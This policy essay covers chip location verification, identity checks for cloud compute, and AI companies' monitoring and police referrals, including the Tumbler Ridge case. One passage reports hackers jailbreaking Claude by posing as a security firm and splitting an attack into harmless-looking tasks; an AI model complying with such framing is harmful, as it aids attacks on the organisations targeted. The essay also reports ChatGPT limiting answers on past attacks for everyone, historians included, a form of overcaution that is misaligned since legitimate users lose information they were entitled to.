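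People who own a single card stand to lose the most privacy, because the card's history is also theirs. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the 2025 bill covered chips in two export control categories. The fastest gaming cards have sometimes exceeded the limits in those categories, so Nvidia made a slower version of one for China. If the final rule included such cards, a log could show which city a gamer or an independent researcher in Kuala Lumpur was in and when their computer was on. Although a 20-mile circle would not identify a home, the card's reply also carries an internet address, which an internet provider can often match to a household.

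American constitutional law would probably offer that person little help, even after the *Chatrie* ruling on phone location data, because the act concerns chips outside the United States and foreigners abroad generally cannot rely on the Fourth Amendment. Exempting people who own one or two cards would protect nearly all private owners, but it would also give smugglers a reason to buy in small batches. The exemption might therefore need to depend on how many cards a buyer had acquired in total.

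The act's purpose does not require detailed location data. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports it, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A server could check whether a chip is in the expected country, report only yes or no, and discard the measurements. CSET proposed that a certified third party run the servers, instead of BIS or a chipmaker, to avoid conflicts of interest, but this would also make it easier to limit what the government receives. The government would then learn about the chips that failed the check and have no location history for the others.

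### The quarrel over feasibility and hidden access

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's own staff had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

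Nvidia's later actions support Foster. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to combat smuggling. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software already covered more than 100,000 chips and used signal delays and other server data. This makes it hard to call the method "infeasible". It is fairer to call it "untested", since cooperative customers are a poor test of whether it can withstand smugglers.

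Nvidia's public objection has been about security. In August 2025 it promised "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued that any built-in control would give hackers a single point to attack, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, extends the argument to the systems the chips run, including those of American allies.

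The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, replies that the bill requires none of these things. Timed signals use security features that advanced chips already have, and operators can choose audits for data centres that they keep off the internet. Companies, not the government, would show where the chips were. The comparison with Clipper is weak for a simple signal, because Clipper let officials read people's conversations, while this signal indicates how far away a chip is. Still, any software that accepts outside messages gives attackers something new to probe, and a mandate would put the same software on a very large number of valuable machines.

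On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims that Nvidia chips could already be located and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one. A year later, after the bills moved into the defence package, the Chinese government called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

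Supporters can answer that a published mechanism with limits set by law is the opposite of hidden access. They also expect tracking to help sales, because American officials could approve exports to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia with less fear that the chips would end up in China. Several companies made a similar case in a public letter. Limits in American law may not persuade foreign buyers, because Congress can change them. Publishing the software so that outsiders could confirm what it sends would reassure buyers more.

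### If the mechanism could do more

Fleet Intelligence already collects more than location. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service for keeping data centres running well, with readings on power use, errors and how hard each chip was working. Within a year it had become compulsory for some customers, to combat smuggling. This is function creep, even if the reason is a good one. It also happened without a statute, so a small cloud company that objects has no regulator to appeal to. Such a company also has few other places to buy comparable chips.

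Measurements of how heavily chips are used can suggest that a company is training a large model, because training keeps thousands of chips running near full capacity for weeks. A mechanism that reported the programs themselves could reveal much more, such as a university's unpublished research or the patient records a hospital was analysing. Officials would then be monitoring what people do with their computers, which none of the arguments about smuggling requires.

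Remote disabling raises a different problem. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early technical study of timed signals, suggested that regulators might eventually lock or slow down chips in restricted places. Without such a measure, a smuggled chip that stops responding to location checks can go on training models in China for years. But locking a chip punishes its owner before anyone has proved a breach, and a hospital in Johor with a bad connection could lose the use of its computers overnight. Someone who stole the controls could shut down data centres across whole countries, and the United States could threaten to do the same in a trade dispute.

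A clause in the act prevents anyone from reading it as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing limits a chip outside a set area). The Center for AI Safety quotes this clause and maintains that the act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but Nvidia could still install one voluntarily and Congress could require one in another law. The March 2026 text also requires the Commerce Department to study stronger mechanisms and lets it mandate those it finds appropriate. Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and could not connect until someone had verified it.

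## Identity checks on people who rent computing power

A timed signal can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not that a company in Shenzhen is using it over the internet. For years American law generally allowed this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could therefore rent them. Some researchers and officials want cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, and they usually model their proposals on bank regulation.

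### What the banking rules have achieved

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made American banks keep records of their customers' dealings and report large cash transactions to the government. After September 11, Congress also made them verify a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number when opening an account. Banks must watch accounts for unusual behaviour, and generally have to file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when a transaction of $5,000 or more looks criminal. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report, and because of the third-party doctrine no judge has to approve it.

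Banks largely ignored the reporting rules at first. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recounts that regulators did not enforce the rules between 1972 and 1985. Regulators then fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reporting rose sharply. A bank still risks a heavy penalty for failing to file a report but none for filing a needless one, so it has good reason to file whenever in doubt.

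FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, along with nearly 21 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000. Banks see no result from most of these reports. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them. Their systems had raised about 16 million alerts in a year, from which staff filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the typical bank, police or prosecutors followed up on about 4% of reports. If that rate held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. The true share of reports that investigators use is probably higher, because the banks want lighter rules and an agency can use a report without telling the bank. Congress's auditors, who had the government's search logs for the cash reports, found that agencies had looked at only about 5% of those filed between 2014 and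 2023.

Investigators nonetheless value the database. In a survey by the same auditors, 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The tax service's criminal investigators have said that the main suspect appears in a report in more than 80% of the cases they recommend for prosecution. That figure does not show whether the reports started those cases or changed their results, which the oversight board asked about the NSA's phone records.

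Estimates of the cost vary widely. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, put American spending on financial crime compliance at $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim cite this figure, which covers more than the Bank Secrecy Act. The congressional auditors found that 11 banks spent between 0.4% and 2.4% of their operating expenses on complying with the act itself.

In the harshest assessment, *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that such rules worldwide deprive criminals of less than 0.1% of their proceeds, and that compliance costs over a hundred times as much as the authorities recover. The first figure depends on the total that criminals earn, which nobody knows. In 2018, Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued that the available data were too poor to evaluate the system. Pol's cost comparison also counts recovered money as the main benefit,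 although the reports may help to convict people or deter the crime. But supporters have no reliable estimate of how many crimes the rules prevent.

The TD Bank case is better evidence that checks have some deterrent effect. The bank neglected its duties, and three groups laundered more than $670 million through its accounts. It pleaded guilty in October 2024 and paid about $3 billion. Criminals evidently look for a bank with weak checks, which suggests that strong checks inconvenience them, although some of the money presumably moves elsewhere.

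The system also burdens lawful customers. A bank can close the account of a customer it finds risky, and it often can't explain why because the reports are secret. In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American charities working abroad described trouble with banks, mostly delayed transfers and extra demands for documents, and about 6% had lost accounts. These charities often work in war zones, where a bank earns little from serving them and risks a large fine.

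Reporting thresholds also harmed people who had earned their money legally. Congress made it a crime to split cash deposits into amounts below $10,000 to avoid a report, a practice called structuring, even when the money comes from a legal source. In 2017 a Treasury inspector general reviewed a sample of cases in which the IRS had seized money for structuring. Where the source could be established, about nine in ten owners had earned the money legally. Congress limited such seizures in 2019.

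### The proposal for cloud providers

Egan and Heim wanted to copy banks' identity checks but apply them to very few customers. The checks would start at the amount of computing used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. A cloud provider would identify any customer approaching that level, keep records, and report the customer to the Commerce Department if it matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government.

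They preferred this to banning Chinese customers from the cloud. An exporter cannot recall a chip after selling it, whereas a cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer is using and cut off access at any time. A ban might also push Chinese companies towards other suppliers, and American officials would then know less about what those companies were doing.

The scheme relies on data that providers already hold. They charge by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), and anyone who knows a chip's speed can convert chip-hours into an upper limit on the number of calculations. Egan and Heim would also have providers collect company documents, lists of directors and a general statement of what the computing was for. Providers would record the full names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of key staff and owners. That is a lot of personal information,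 but at such a high threshold it might concern a few hundred people, most of them executives.

The risk profile is harder to defend. Some of its suggested warning signs are specific, such as an owner on a sanctions list or a request for far more computing than leading models need. Another is a director or senior manager with a current post at a research institution in a "country of concern". That sign would have flagged many of the scientists the China Initiative investigated, and in most cases it would indicate nothing about what a company planned to train. The harm may be small if a report leads only to a conversation, but if it leads a provider to drop the customer, companies will have a reason not to appoint Chinese scientists to their boards.

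### The Commerce Department's broader version

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring much wider identity checks. They would have applied to every foreign customer of an American cloud provider, and to customers of foreign companies that resold American services. The checks would have covered any rental of processing power, storage or networks on which customers could run their own software, with no minimum spend and no exemption for free trials.

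Providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, along with the IP address and time of each login. They would have kept these records for two years after the account closed. To determine which customers were foreign, they would have had to collect some information about every customer, including Americans.

The same proposal required providers to tell the department, generally within 15 days, when a foreign customer's transaction could result in training a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The executive order behind it used an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. Providers' reports would have covered both the customer and the training run.

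The identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to disguise their attacks. The checks had no minimum because a hacker needs only a cheap server. The reports on AI training came from President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and left his own in place, but the department had not finalised the rule, so identity checks were still not required four years after he ordered them.

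The Biden administration used the proposal's AI threshold of 10^26 again in its short-lived January 2025 rule on exporting model weights, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes.

### How many customers a threshold reaches

To estimate roughly how much computing 10^26 operations represents, assume a chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, about that of Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. Assume too that it averages 40% of that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and that it rents for $2.50 an hour.

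1. Each chip performs 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.
2. The training run needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
3. Dividing by 3,600 gives about 69 million chip-hours.
4. At $2.50 each, these cost about $174 million.
5. To finish in 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the customer needs about 32,000 chips.

Different assumptions would change the bill, but not enough for the checks to cover ordinary customers. If the chips run at 30% of their top speed, the bill rises to about $231 million. A chip twice as fast would halve the chip-hours but would cost more per hour.

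Few organisations can spend that much on one model. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 45 and 148 models would pass 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and one developer may train several of them. Many of these developers have their own data centres or long contracts with a cloud company that knows them well. Identity checks at this level would mostly record famous companies. They would improve security mainly by exposing an unknown company that suddenly wanted 30,000 chips, or a front for a buyer under sanctions.

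Each time the threshold falls by a factor of ten, so does the bill:

| Training threshold (operations) | Chip-hours | Rental bill | Chips needed for 90 days | Who could plausibly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 69 million | $174 million | 32,000 | The largest AI developers |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $17 million | 3,200 | Well-funded AI companies |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | $1.7 million | 320 | Start-ups and national laboratories |
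| 10^23 | 69,000 | $174,000 | 32 | University groups with a good grant |
| 10^22 | 6,900 | $17,000 | 3 | Small businesses and some individuals |

Governments already use some of the lower figures for other purposes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Biden's order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a relatively small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme would miss such models. They would manage those risks in other ways, because monitoring everyone who trained a model would produce too much information to be useful.

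Two trends would bring more people into the scheme over time. Computing is getting cheaper, so more customers can afford any given number of operations, and developers are learning to get the same results with less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in a little over two years. If the threshold stays fixed, the checks will miss increasingly capable models, but lowering it would mean identifying many more customers. Egan and Heim therefore want regular reviews, which could also raise the threshold if society becomes better at coping with AI.

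A threshold can change without a vote, as it has in bank regulation. Officials set the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash in the early 1970s and never adjusted it for inflation, which would have raised it to about $75,000 today. In 2025 FinCEN lowered the threshold to $200 for money-transfer businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border, then raised it to $1,000 after lawsuits. A statute that fixed the compute threshold and let only Congress lower it would protect ordinary customers more reliably than a regulator's promise to monitor only frontier-scale computing.

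### The Remote Access Security Act and the 2026 rules

Congress has been working on a different approach, treating the rental of a controlled chip like its export. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before, as the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) announced. Wyden is one of the Senate's best-known critics of surveillance, so the bill's supporters include people who take privacy seriously.

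Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act see an obvious gap in the existing chip controls. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, told the House that a company that can't buy a chip shouldn't be able to rent it either. ARI's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged senators to pass the bill quickly so that BIS could fully enforce the controls. The argument is strong, if limited, since a rented chip can train the same model as one in the customer's own building.

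The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, covers access over a network by any "foreign person" if the commerce secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That is broader than some of the bill's supporters suggested. Michael Baumgartner, for example, told the House that it covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The definition also includes "negligent" access, though the bill does not lower the standard for criminal guilt. Depending on how officials applied these terms, the bill might cover a French start-up or even a foreign student in Boston who logs in to a computer in Virginia.

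The bill does not require identity checks, but a provider that could be penalised for carelessness would have to make them. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that the bill leaves BIS to decide which chips, countries and uses to control. Before issuing rules, BIS would have to tell two congressional committees what risk the rules address and how they might affect the economy, but not how they might affect privacy. The Senate had not voted on the bill by the end of July. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argued that the Senate should broaden its definition of cloud infrastructure.

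In June, two members of the House proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A company that doesn't have to report has less reason to flood the government with doubtful cases than a bank that fears a fine. But each company could decide for itself what looked suspicious, so customers would have trouble predicting what might lead to a report.

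In January 2026, without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing some chip sales to China on condition that the buyer used "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026). American officials were therefore relying on Chinese companies to screen their own customers.

A much larger rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers subsidiaries of these companies. A data centre already serving them has 90 days to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. BIS (2026)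 announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule sets its limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. On the assumptions used above, these would cost about $17 million a year to rent and would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore far below the scale of a frontier training run. It applies to the computing a data centre supplies at one time rather than the total that goes into a particular model.

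The rule requires data centres to investigate whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. A data centre cannot know which customers are Chinese-owned until it has asked, so German and Indian companies will have to document their ownership too. But the test depends on where a company and its parent have their headquarters, not where its staff were born, so it is clearly better on equal treatment than Egan and Heim's risk profile.

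BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they send monthly reports to the government. A local cloud company in Kuala Lumpur cannot use this exemption.

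The rule may lead data centres to turn away Chinese clients, much as banks closed customers' accounts. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. The rule does not ban such clients, and BIS will consider licences case by case. But a small data centre may decide that a Chinese university's business is not worth the legal fees, even if the university wants 50 chips. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. It is too early to know what the rule has caught or whom it has hurt.

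### What identity checks would expose

Cheap anonymous servers have uses that a government should want to protect. An exiled journalist can rent one for a few dollars a month to publish a banned newspaper or help readers at home get around censorship. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have created a record of that journalist's name, payments and login times. Even if the American government never misused the record, the journalist's own government would have a strong motive to steal it. Requiring identity checks only above a threshold of 10^26 operations would remove this problem, because a newspaper needs far less than that amount of computing, which costs $174 million.

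Identity records leak even when their holders mean well. In October 2025 the messaging company Discord announced that hackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor held to check users' ages. Government files leak too. A Treasury official gave a journalist more than 2,100 suspicious activity reports. Newspapers around the world used them in 2020 to expose serious failings at large banks, but the reports also named people who had never been convicted of a crime.

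Foreign companies also have a commercial objection. The American government would learn from reports on their training runs which of them was building a large model and roughly when it would be ready. A European developer competing with American companies would have to trust officials not to pass this on, or rent from a provider outside American control. If it rented elsewhere, American cloud companies would lose business and the government would get no information.

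Checks on foreigners may also spread to Americans. Egan and Heim openly want a basis for domestic regulation, and suggest that providers could eventually confirm that customers follow required safety practices before granting them access. They also suggest the rules might cover companies that train models on their own chips. This fits their purpose, since Americans can misuse models too. But whether an American company could train a model would then depend on a law passed to keep Chinese companies from renting chips, and the law's supporters would not have had to defend that use in Congress.

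Egan and Heim reply to privacy critics that the scheme needs no access to a customer's code or data. The order and the bill show the chip-hours, the type of chips and how they are connected. This is a serious advantage over reading conversations with a model, and these records are probably enough to find very large customers.

Billing data is less useful for judging what customers are doing with the computing power they rent. Training a model and running a finished one for millions of users can both take a great deal of computing, and Egan and Heim accept that a provider cannot always tell them apart. A bill also does not show whether a biology model will design vaccines or pathogens. Money laundering often leaves a pattern in the transactions, such as cash arriving at one branch and leaving for another country the same day, but a customer planning to misuse AI may have the same bill as any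 other. Officials who find that billing data yields few leads will be tempted to ask for more data, but some cloud services encrypt data during processing so that even the provider can't read it.

A customer could also evade the checks by splitting a project among several providers, as people split cash deposits to avoid bank reports. To detect this, providers would have to share information about customers, which might breach competition law and would create a pooled record of who was renting what. Many innocent customers already use several cloud providers to get a better price or to keep working when one fails. Treating that pattern as proof of evasion could harm them, as it harmed people whose lawfully earned cash was seized because of how they deposited it.

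### Inspecting the records

American law distinguishes between making a business keep records and letting officials inspect them on demand. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and room, keep the details for 90 days, and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement 5–4.

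The hotels objected that an owner who doubted an officer's reasons for demanding the records had to comply or risk arrest on the spot. They did not dispute that the city could make them keep the records. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the majority, held that the owner must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty. She considered this a small burden on the police, because an officer could issue a simple administrative subpoena without showing probable cause, and most owners would comply. An officer who feared that an owner would alter the register could guard it until a judge ruled.

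Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought surprise inspections were a reasonable way to stop criminals using cheap motels for prostitution and human trafficking. He would have treated hotels as a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners expect unannounced inspections. The majority replied that the Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and scrapping cars. It feared that a longer list would turn the exception into the rule. The government might argue that renting out export-controlled chips belongs on the list, but the Court's reluctance to add hotels makes that argument difficult.

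A cloud law could therefore probably require identity records, if companies could contest a demand for them before paying a fine. *Patel* applies less directly to a duty to send reports automatically. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*. But in 2019 a federal judge in New York relied on *Patel* to block a city law that would have made Airbnb hand over data on its local hosts every month. He objected to the scale of the demand, which covered every host whether or not they were suspected of breaking housing rules. By that reasoning, a rule that requires a report only when a customer crosses a high threshold would be much easier to defend in court than one that requires a monthly list of everyone who rents a server.

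Only the business can invoke the protection in *Patel*, not the guest. A cloud provider that wants good relations with its regulator, or hopes to sell it computing power, can hand over its customers' records without asking for a judge's review, and the customers may never find out.

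## Monitoring what people ask AI models

People type their questions and plans into AI models, so the companies that run them have much better evidence of intent than cloud providers, whose bills show how much computing a customer used but little about why. American communications law generally bars companies from reading users' messages, but *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) lists several exceptions. A company can rely on the user's consent or on the need to run and protect its service. It may also warn the authorities when it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, but it has no clear duty to do so. The largest AI companies therefore decide for themselves what to look for and when to call the police.

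### From a flagged message to a police report

In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explains how it monitors users. Automated systems scan what people write and their account activity. Some are classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless, and others match files against lists of known illegal material. When a system flags an account, a trained reviewer reads the exchange and the conversations around it. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case to investigators. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Banned users can appeal, but users whom OpenAI reports to the police may not find out until officers arrive.

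OpenAI handles threats of suicide differently. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reported in 2025 that ChatGPT directed suicidal users to professional help and that OpenAI did not refer them to the police.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. One former reviewer felt she had been reading people's diaries for a living.

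The longer a company keeps conversations, the longer outsiders can seek them for their own purposes. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, with exceptions for security and legal duties. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has said it may keep flagged conversations for two years and its classifiers' scores for seven. In 2025 a judge hearing a copyright suit by *The New York Times* made OpenAI preserve even deleted chats for several months, and the court later ordered it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT had copied its articles. The users who wrote the messages had no part in the dispute.

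Governments are also asking for more. Under a policy that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gives them user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and the company's earlier reports give the number of requests:

| Type of request | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
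|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as a name or email address | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content of conversations | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content but only one of ten emergency requests. It evidently does not treat every claim of an emergency as sufficient grounds for disclosure.

OpenAI now contacts the police more often than governments request user conversations from it. It made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users early that year, so the company referred roughly one user in 4.5 million. OpenAI did not break the figure down, and it gave no baseline either, as Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3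 2026*. Without knowing what came of the referrals, outsiders cannot tell how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

Less is public about Anthropic's referrals. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes two in six weeks and criticises the company for publishing no threshold for either. In one, a user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Any company would report such a threat, but a published standard would help show that Anthropic protects strangers equally.

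### What monitoring has caught

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity that it later attributed to hackers backed by the Chinese state. They had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own.

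Anthropic spent ten days working out the scale of the campaign, banning accounts and warning victims, and published its account in November. The hackers had already broken into a few of their targets, so monitoring did not prevent the first intrusions, but it probably cut the campaign short. Some security specialists complained that the report left out the technical details they needed to check it or to search their own networks for the same hackers.

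OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to cheat young Indonesian men. OpenAI estimated that the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month (Sophia, 2026). OpenAI also banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had planned a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. Its investigators then found public posts that matched the tactics the user had described, some of them aimed at Chinese dissidents abroad. Companies choose which cases to publish, so these reports show that monitoring sometimes works but not how often.

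In March 2026, a 25-year-old bank analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and soon he was threatening to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the county sheriff's office two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). Officers visited the woman, who had kept screenshots of harassing messages he had sent her. The man pleaded guilty in August to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

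An American man told ChatGPT that he would kill a woman by the end of the month. If he wrote this in March, as *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports, the deadline had passed before the sheriff's office received the messages. He also claimed to have bought guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none. Nobody can know whether OpenAI's referral prevented a murder, but it brought the police to the woman, who was already afraid of him. Her own evidence meant that they did not have to rely on his conversations with ChatGPT.

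### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and a member of staff at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. The Next Web (2026) reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting Canadian police. Company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk, according to Mother Jones (2026). They closed the account and told nobody. She opened another, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning offenders missed. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister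 in a letter that the company found the second account only after her name became public.

*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". (The RCMP is Canada's national police force.) That is plausible but hard to prove. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned to their owner. A report of violent conversations might have led them to look for weapons again, or only to make another visit that changed nothing.

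OpenAI told a Canadian newspaper that referring users to police too often could distress young people when officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims. Such visits can also be dangerous. About a fifth of the people American police have shot dead since 2015 showed signs of mental illness, according to *The Washington Post*'s count.

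After the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user might never mention a target, a method or a date. Under the new criteria, she said, the company would have reported the account. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Those harmed by the looser standard will mainly be people who write about violence without planning any, such as novelists and angry teenagers.

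In October OpenAI also announced restrictions on what ChatGPT tells people. ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so a historian would get the same limited answer as an admirer of the killers. OpenAI was also working on stricter limits for users it predicted were under 18, even if their chats showed no sign of violent intent.

The victims' lawsuits concern who made the decision in June 2025 not to alert the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported that seven families sued in April 2026 and thirty people who had been at the school sued in September. The September complaints allege that OpenAI's trained investigators wanted to call the police and that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the allegation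 about the department's head "absolutely false" and denied that public relations played any part. No court has decided who is right. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

OpenAI also fought to keep the attacker's chats confidential, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and an American law on stored communications. Owen (2026) reports in *Tumbler Ridge* that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected these arguments and ordered most of the text released. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. The judge allowed narrow redactions, such as removing instructions for making explosives or other weapons. Publication will help people judge whether the warning signs were clear, but it also shows other users that a court may make public what they tell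 a chatbot.

Four Canadian privacy regulators concluded in May that OpenAI had broken privacy laws, after an investigation that began in 2023, long before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* reports that the federal commissioner also asked what duty organisations should have to disclose risks, and said that the law might be amended. British Columbia's commissioner is investigating the Tumbler Ridge case separately and wants to see how OpenAI handled its users' conversations. OpenAI has asked a court to review the commissioner's order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

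David Eby, British Columbia's premier, has called for a national threshold above which AI companies must report threats. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that voluntary reporting leaves safety to "the same people who make money from it". He has a point, since users and potential victims can't hold a company to a standard it can change whenever it likes. Civil liberties groups worry more about where the information goes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has urged AI companies to insist on warrants and to fight bulk demands for chats in court.

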